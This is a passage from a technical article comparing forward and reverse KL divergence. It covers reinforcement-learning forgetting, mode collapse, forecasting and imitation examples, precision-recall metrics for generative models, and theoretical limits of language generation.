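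*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses variety more directly than these three comparisons do, proposing other f-divergences as a remedy for falling pass@k. According to Dymetman, the paper's forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties improved both pass@k and accuracy on a single attempt. A penalty can help pass@k in one setting and hurt accuracy in another because the two measures can rank models differently. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a single-attempt accuracy and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time is right less often on the first attempt, but its pass@10 is 97%.

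### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's existing skills better than finetuning by maximum likelihood did. The tendency of reverse KL to drop modes would suggest the opposite. The researchers trained models on one task at a time and measured the gain in accuracy on that task and the average drop on others. Finetuning used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

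| Task trained on | Llama 3.1 8B, finetuning | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, finetuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate when finetuning models on their own initial correct answers reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short on the new task even with more training.

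Chen and colleagues explain the result with a small simulation in which the target has an "old" mode for existing skills and a "new" mode for the task. When the model was a single Gaussian, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old mode, as is usually expected. By the time the model overlapped sufficiently with the new mode, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two components, the old overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL. Forward KL stretched the second component towards the new mode and took probability from the first, while reverse KL moved the second component and left the first in place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation.

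However, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because its forward KL runs drew data only from the new mode. If the data had included both modes, forward KL would have penalised a model for abandoning either. Actual finetuning data have the same limitation, since they cover the new task but not the skills the model might lose.

Their experiments on language models suggest that forgetting depends on where the training data comes from. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less but forgot about as little in most cases. Finetuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused substantial forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data,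 finetuning caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary finetuning.

That last method uses the maximum likelihood loss, which would normally count as forward KL. But if the model wrote new answers at every step, the gradient on the correct ones would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)\,\nabla\log q(x)]$$

up to a scale factor for each question, with r equal to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This is also the REINFORCE gradient. Once the data come from the model itself, the same update fits either description, so the name of the loss does not predict how much the model will forget.

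A model can keep its general knowledge while learning to solve every arithmetic puzzle in the same way, so retaining other skills does not guarantee varied answers. The accuracy scores of Chen and colleagues would not show this loss of variety. Zucchet and Linderman found that the direction of KL affected entropy more than the source of the training texts did, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the source of the texts mattered most for forgetting.

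## Which failure costs more, and how to detect each

The better direction of KL depends on what the samples are for. If a model stops giving all but one of the correct answers, that matters little to someone who needs only one, but it can matter a great deal to someone who needs to know everything that might happen.

### One obstacle, two uses

Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or the right equally often. Their paths run about 2 metres from its centre, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and a car that comes within 1 metre of the centre hits it. If a controller draws its sideways position from a single Gaussian, the training objective determines how often it crashes:

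| Controller | Mean position | Standard deviation | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL, spread fixed | 0 m | 0.3 m | 99.9% |
| Forward KL, spread free | 0 m | 2.02 m | 38% |
| Reverse KL | 2 m to one side | 0.3 m | 0.04% |

The reverse KL controller always passes on the same side, which is as safe as the human drivers.

Suppose the same Gaussians forecast where an oncoming driver will go, and our car takes whichever side the forecast leaves free. The reverse KL forecast puts almost no probability on one side, so our car would go there, but so do half of the oncoming drivers. The wide Gaussian wrongly puts 38% on the obstacle, but it also puts about 24% on each real route, so our car would wait. The narrow Gaussian centred on the obstacle is bad for both uses.

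In *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019), Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues say that a predictor should identify all possible future motions. Their example is a vehicle slowing at a junction, which might turn either way. Yuan and Kitani give the example of a neighbouring car that will probably drive straight on but could merge into our lane.

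Suppose that in the merging example a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, and braking always prevents it. Our car should then brake whenever the chance of a merge exceeds 0.1%. If the true chance is 2%, a forecast of zero does as much harm per encounter, on average, as braking 20 times, while a forecast of 10% makes the car brake once, just as the correct forecast would. Overestimates can also do harm, since a forecaster that gave every impossible merge a probability of 0.2% would make the car brake constantly.

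### Imitating one of several experts

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues for reverse KL for the controller in this example. In imitation learning, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns from an expert's demonstrations. The paper argues that if the expert has several good ways to do a task, learning one of them is often enough. It also shows that behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's actions, minimises forward KL, and that GAIL, a common adversarial method, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

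Their simplest test has three actions. The expert chooses *a* and *b* equally often and never chooses *c*. The learner can always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or follow a mixed policy that sometimes chooses *c*. If the mixed policy chooses *c* 20% of the time, the divergences are:

| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon (λ = ½) | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always *a* | infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |
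| Mixed | 0.22 | 0.07 | infinite |

Forward KL would favour the mixed policy even if that policy chose *c* 99% of the time, while Jensen–Shannon favours it as long as the policy chooses *c* less than half the time.

Ke and colleagues also used a three-by-three grid in which the expert went around either side of an undesirable centre square. They computed the exact divergence of every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best under the other two divergences interpolated between them. Because this comparison involves no training, it isolates the effect of the objective. The result doesn't apply to policies that can reproduce both routes, such as one that first picks a side and then steers.

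Their larger experiments, on simulated robots, don't test the argument. The demonstrations came from a trained policy with only one way of moving, and both methods tended to get stuck until the researchers mixed in some of the task's true reward. Reverse KL then did better than GAIL on three of the six robots and about equally well on the rest.

Reverse KL is also hard to estimate from demonstrations. Ke and colleagues train a discriminator that gives a lower bound on the divergence, so a low loss doesn't guarantee good imitation. An accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples, though estimation is easier if the learner can query the expert about the situations it reaches. Ke and colleagues also suggest adding known constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, as a separate penalty, much as the cost map in R2P2 does.

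### When the event of interest is in a small mode

A simulator of rare events can fail completely by dropping a mode that barely affects reverse KL. Suppose a dam breaks only in a kind of storm that comes in 1% of years, and half of those storms break it. The true risk is then 0.5% a year. Here are the estimates from three flawed weather simulators:

| Simulator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Estimated yearly risk |
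| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never produces the storm | infinite | 0.01 | 0% |
| 10% impossible weather, harmless to the dam | 0.105 | infinite | 0.45% |
| 10% impossible weather, always breaks the dam | 0.105 | infinite | 10.45% |

Running the first simulator for longer doesn't help. The third simulator's estimate is also badly wrong, even though its forward KL is the same as the second's, so covering every mode doesn't guarantee a good estimate. But an engineer can inspect the third simulator's failures and discard those with impossible weather, which isn't possible with the first simulator because it produces no failures.

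### What single scores miss

Likelihood barely penalizes stray samples, as Theis and colleagues showed with a white-noise mixture. Human ratings of one output at a time miss mode collapse, since a model that repeats a single excellent picture gets top ratings. Showing raters a sheet of pictures helps only if the collapse is severe. If a model can produce just 100 different pictures, all equally likely, a sheet of 20 contains a repeat 87% of the time. With 10,000 different pictures, the chance falls to about 2%.

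In forecasting, a common score is average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual paths. It can favour a path that nobody takes. For the drivers at the obstacle, considering only their sideways positions, the scores are:

| Forecast | Average distance | Average squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight into the obstacle | 2.00 m | 4.09 m² |
| Always left | 2.12 m | 8.09 m² |
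| One random path from the true distribution | 2.17 m | 8.18 m² |

The perfect forecaster comes last on both measures.

Researchers often score the best of several sampled paths instead, but that mostly ignores the bad ones. Suppose half of a forecaster's paths run into the obstacle and a quarter pass on each side. At least one of 12 sampled paths will still be on the correct side 97% of the time. Reporting both the average and the best of 12 is therefore more informative than reporting either alone, although neither shows whether the forecast probabilities are right.

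Image scores can hide the same difference. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One drew some of the digits well and left out others, while the other drew all ten badly.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring the two failures separately. Precision is the share of the model's distribution that the target could have produced, and recall is the share of the target's distribution that the model could have produced. A model that matches one of two equal modes has precision 1 and recall 0.5.

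This is ambiguous if both distributions give an outcome some probability but in different amounts. The difference could count against precision or recall, so Sajjadi and colleagues compute a curve. Each positive value of λ gives one point on it:

$$\text{precision} = \sum_x \min(\lambda p(x),\,q(x)), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_x \min\!\left(p(x),\,\frac{q(x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

At λ = 1, both equal 1 minus the total variation distance. We can work out other points for the three-outcome target from the start, p = (0.49, 0.02, 0.49):

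| Point on the curve | A, spread evenly | B, nearly all on one mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best recall at a precision of 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Precision and recall at λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Best precision at a recall of 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

A and B both give every outcome some probability, so the maximum precision and maximum recall on each curve are both 1. Reporting only those maxima would make both models look perfect.

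With real images, nobody knows p(x) or q(x). Sajjadi and colleagues therefore passed real and generated images through a trained classifier, grouped the resulting features into 20 clusters, and compared the numbers of real and generated images in each cluster. They used pictures of clothing to compare seven types of GAN with a variational autoencoder, each with 100 settings. The autoencoders generally had lower precision, higher recall or both. This fits the reputations of the two methods, though the models differ in more than their objectives.

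*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras et al., 2019) found that measuring precision by clustering can fail when generated images are tightly packed together. The paper tested this with truncation, which restricts a generator's noise to typical values, trading variety for quality. As truncation was relaxed on a face generator, precision measured by clustering rose even though the images were getting worse.

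Their own method draws a sphere around each real image's features, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. They used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, with k = 3. In the truncation test, precision fell and recall rose, as they should.

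To see how the method works and how it can go wrong, suppose the real data are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and k = 1.

| Generated numbers | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 6 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first model covers half of the data and gets the right scores. In the second, the stray 6 is 5.3 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so its sphere runs from 0.7 to 11.3 and contains both 10 and 11. This one bad sample raises recall to a perfect score, although the model never produces anything near 10 or 11.

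### Known weaknesses and newer measures

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on simple artificial data, and every measure failed many of the tests. One test used the standard example for forward KL, in which a single wide mode covers two real ones. All six fidelity measures (the precision side of each pair) passed this test, but none of the six diversity measures (the recall side) did.

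Another test gradually moved probability away from nine of ten modes at the same time. Only three of the diversity measures passed. The recall of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues failed because a few remaining samples can make a mode look covered even when it has lost most of its probability.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. Verine and colleagues reported a recall of 8.9% for a story-writing model, but this doesn't mean that the model covers 8.9% of human stories. Comparisons between models are safer, though dataset size can affect those too.

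*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) aims to make scores easier to interpret. Both of its measures use spheres around real images only, so a stray generated sample can't create a huge sphere. Clipped Density counts how many of these spheres contain each generated image. It limits the size of the spheres and how much any one image can add to the score, so a few very typical images can't make up for bad ones. Clipped Coverage counts how many generated images fall inside each sphere, up to a limit.

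They calibrate both scores so that 0.9 matches a sample set that is 90% good and 10% bad. Bad samples therefore lower both scores, while dropped modes should mainly lower Clipped Coverage, so the two scores are more useful together than either is alone. They found the new scores more reliable than the older ones in their own tests, and the new scores also did well on the tests of Räisä and colleagues. But both scores still depend on which network supplies the image features.

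Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, return to the whole curve and estimate it by treating the task as classification. They show that several established measures capture only the curve's extreme values, which failed to separate A from B in the three-outcome example.

### Reporting both cross-entropies

Another option is to report forward and reverse cross-entropy side by side, as Rhinehart and colleagues did for vehicle paths. For the three-outcome target, the values in nats are:

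| Model | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A, spread evenly | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| B, nearly all on one mode | 2.36 | 0.75 |

Reverse cross-entropy has no entropy term, so B scores lower than the perfect model, and a lower score isn't always better. The forward value shows what B misses.

Cross-entropies don't need image features or a choice of *k*. But for photographs or human writing, the reverse cross-entropy needs a substitute for the target's density, and the substitute's errors affect the score. A practical compromise uses held-out likelihood to look for missing modes and a sample-based precision score to look for stray samples.

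### Can a model produce all valid text and nothing else?

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a learner with unlimited examples could avoid both failures. They treat a language as an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, sees random examples from one of them and has to generate new strings from that language. A generator is *consistent* if it eventually produces only valid strings, and it has *breadth* if it can eventually produce every valid string that wasn't among its examples. Failures of breadth make forward KL infinite, and failures of consistency make reverse KL infinite.

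They prove that a generator can't have both properties if the list is not *identifiable*, meaning that no learner can always work out the correct language from examples alone. Most interesting lists aren't identifiable. For example, suppose language *j* contains all the powers of 2 and every whole number up to *j*, and one more language contains every positive whole number. After seeing the powers of 2 and everything up to 1,000, a learner can't tell whether 1,001 is valid. A generator risks an error if it includes 1,001 and risks leaving out almost the entire language if it doesn't.

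The proof assumes that one can determine whether the generator can produce a given string. This is true of any program that writes one token at a time with finite computation for each. Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list for which no generator at all can have both properties. They then extended the result to a broad class of lists, as did *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024).

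This result differs from the trade-off between the two KLs in a misspecified model because the learner here can be arbitrarily flexible but lacks information. The definitions of breadth and consistency are also all-or-nothing. A softmax gives every string some probability, so an ordinary language model has full breadth and is never consistent, even if it would produce an invalid string only once in a billion attempts. The theorem therefore does not bound how often real models make mistakes.

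Kalavasis and colleagues discuss a result by Kalai and Vempala that gives a minimum rate of hallucination. Under certain assumptions, the minimum for a well-calibrated model trained on plenty of data is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the model must hallucinate at least about 20% of the time.

### Partial breadth and occasional errors

Later work studied how much of a language a generator can cover if it doesn't have to cover everything. The examples now come from an adversary, who must eventually show every valid string but can choose the order. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) proved that a generator can eventually stop making errors and still produce at least an eighth of the language. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this guarantee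 to a half, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can show about half of the strings first.

The number example shows how this is possible. Each time a new number that isn't a power of 2 appears, the generator can make a limited number of guesses beyond it. If the language stops at some *j*, new numbers of this kind eventually stop appearing, and the generator stops making wrong guesses. If the language contains every number, they keep appearing and all the guesses are right.

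This strategy can be very slow, since the adversary can show only powers of 2 for any length of time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each string a deadline, earlier for strings that come earlier in the ordering. It proves that for some lists, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee any positive share of the language on time, whatever the deadlines are. In the number example, the generator has to stop guessing during a long run of powers of 2, so it misses the deadlines.

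Allowing errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero restores the guarantee to a half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position. For example, if the deadline for the *i*-th string is *i*², the error rate after *t* steps has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. At a million steps, 1/√t is 0.1%, or about a thousand errors in total.

However, allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list. For one of them, a generator can eventually stop making errors but can't guarantee covering any positive share of the language, even if it is allowed more errors. For other collections, generation is possible only above a certain error rate, which can be anywhere from just over zero to 100%.

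Examples of invalid strings change the result more than tolerance for errors does. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner shown both valid and invalid strings, labelled as such, can achieve consistency with full breadth for every numbered list of languages. In the number example, learning that 1,001 is invalid would rule out the language of all numbers. They take this result as support for training language models on human feedback, which can mark outputs as wrong. The proof shows that such feedback can supply the missing information, but not that current training methods use it to preserve variety. In Dymetman's experiments, a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards still collapsed to a single correct answer.
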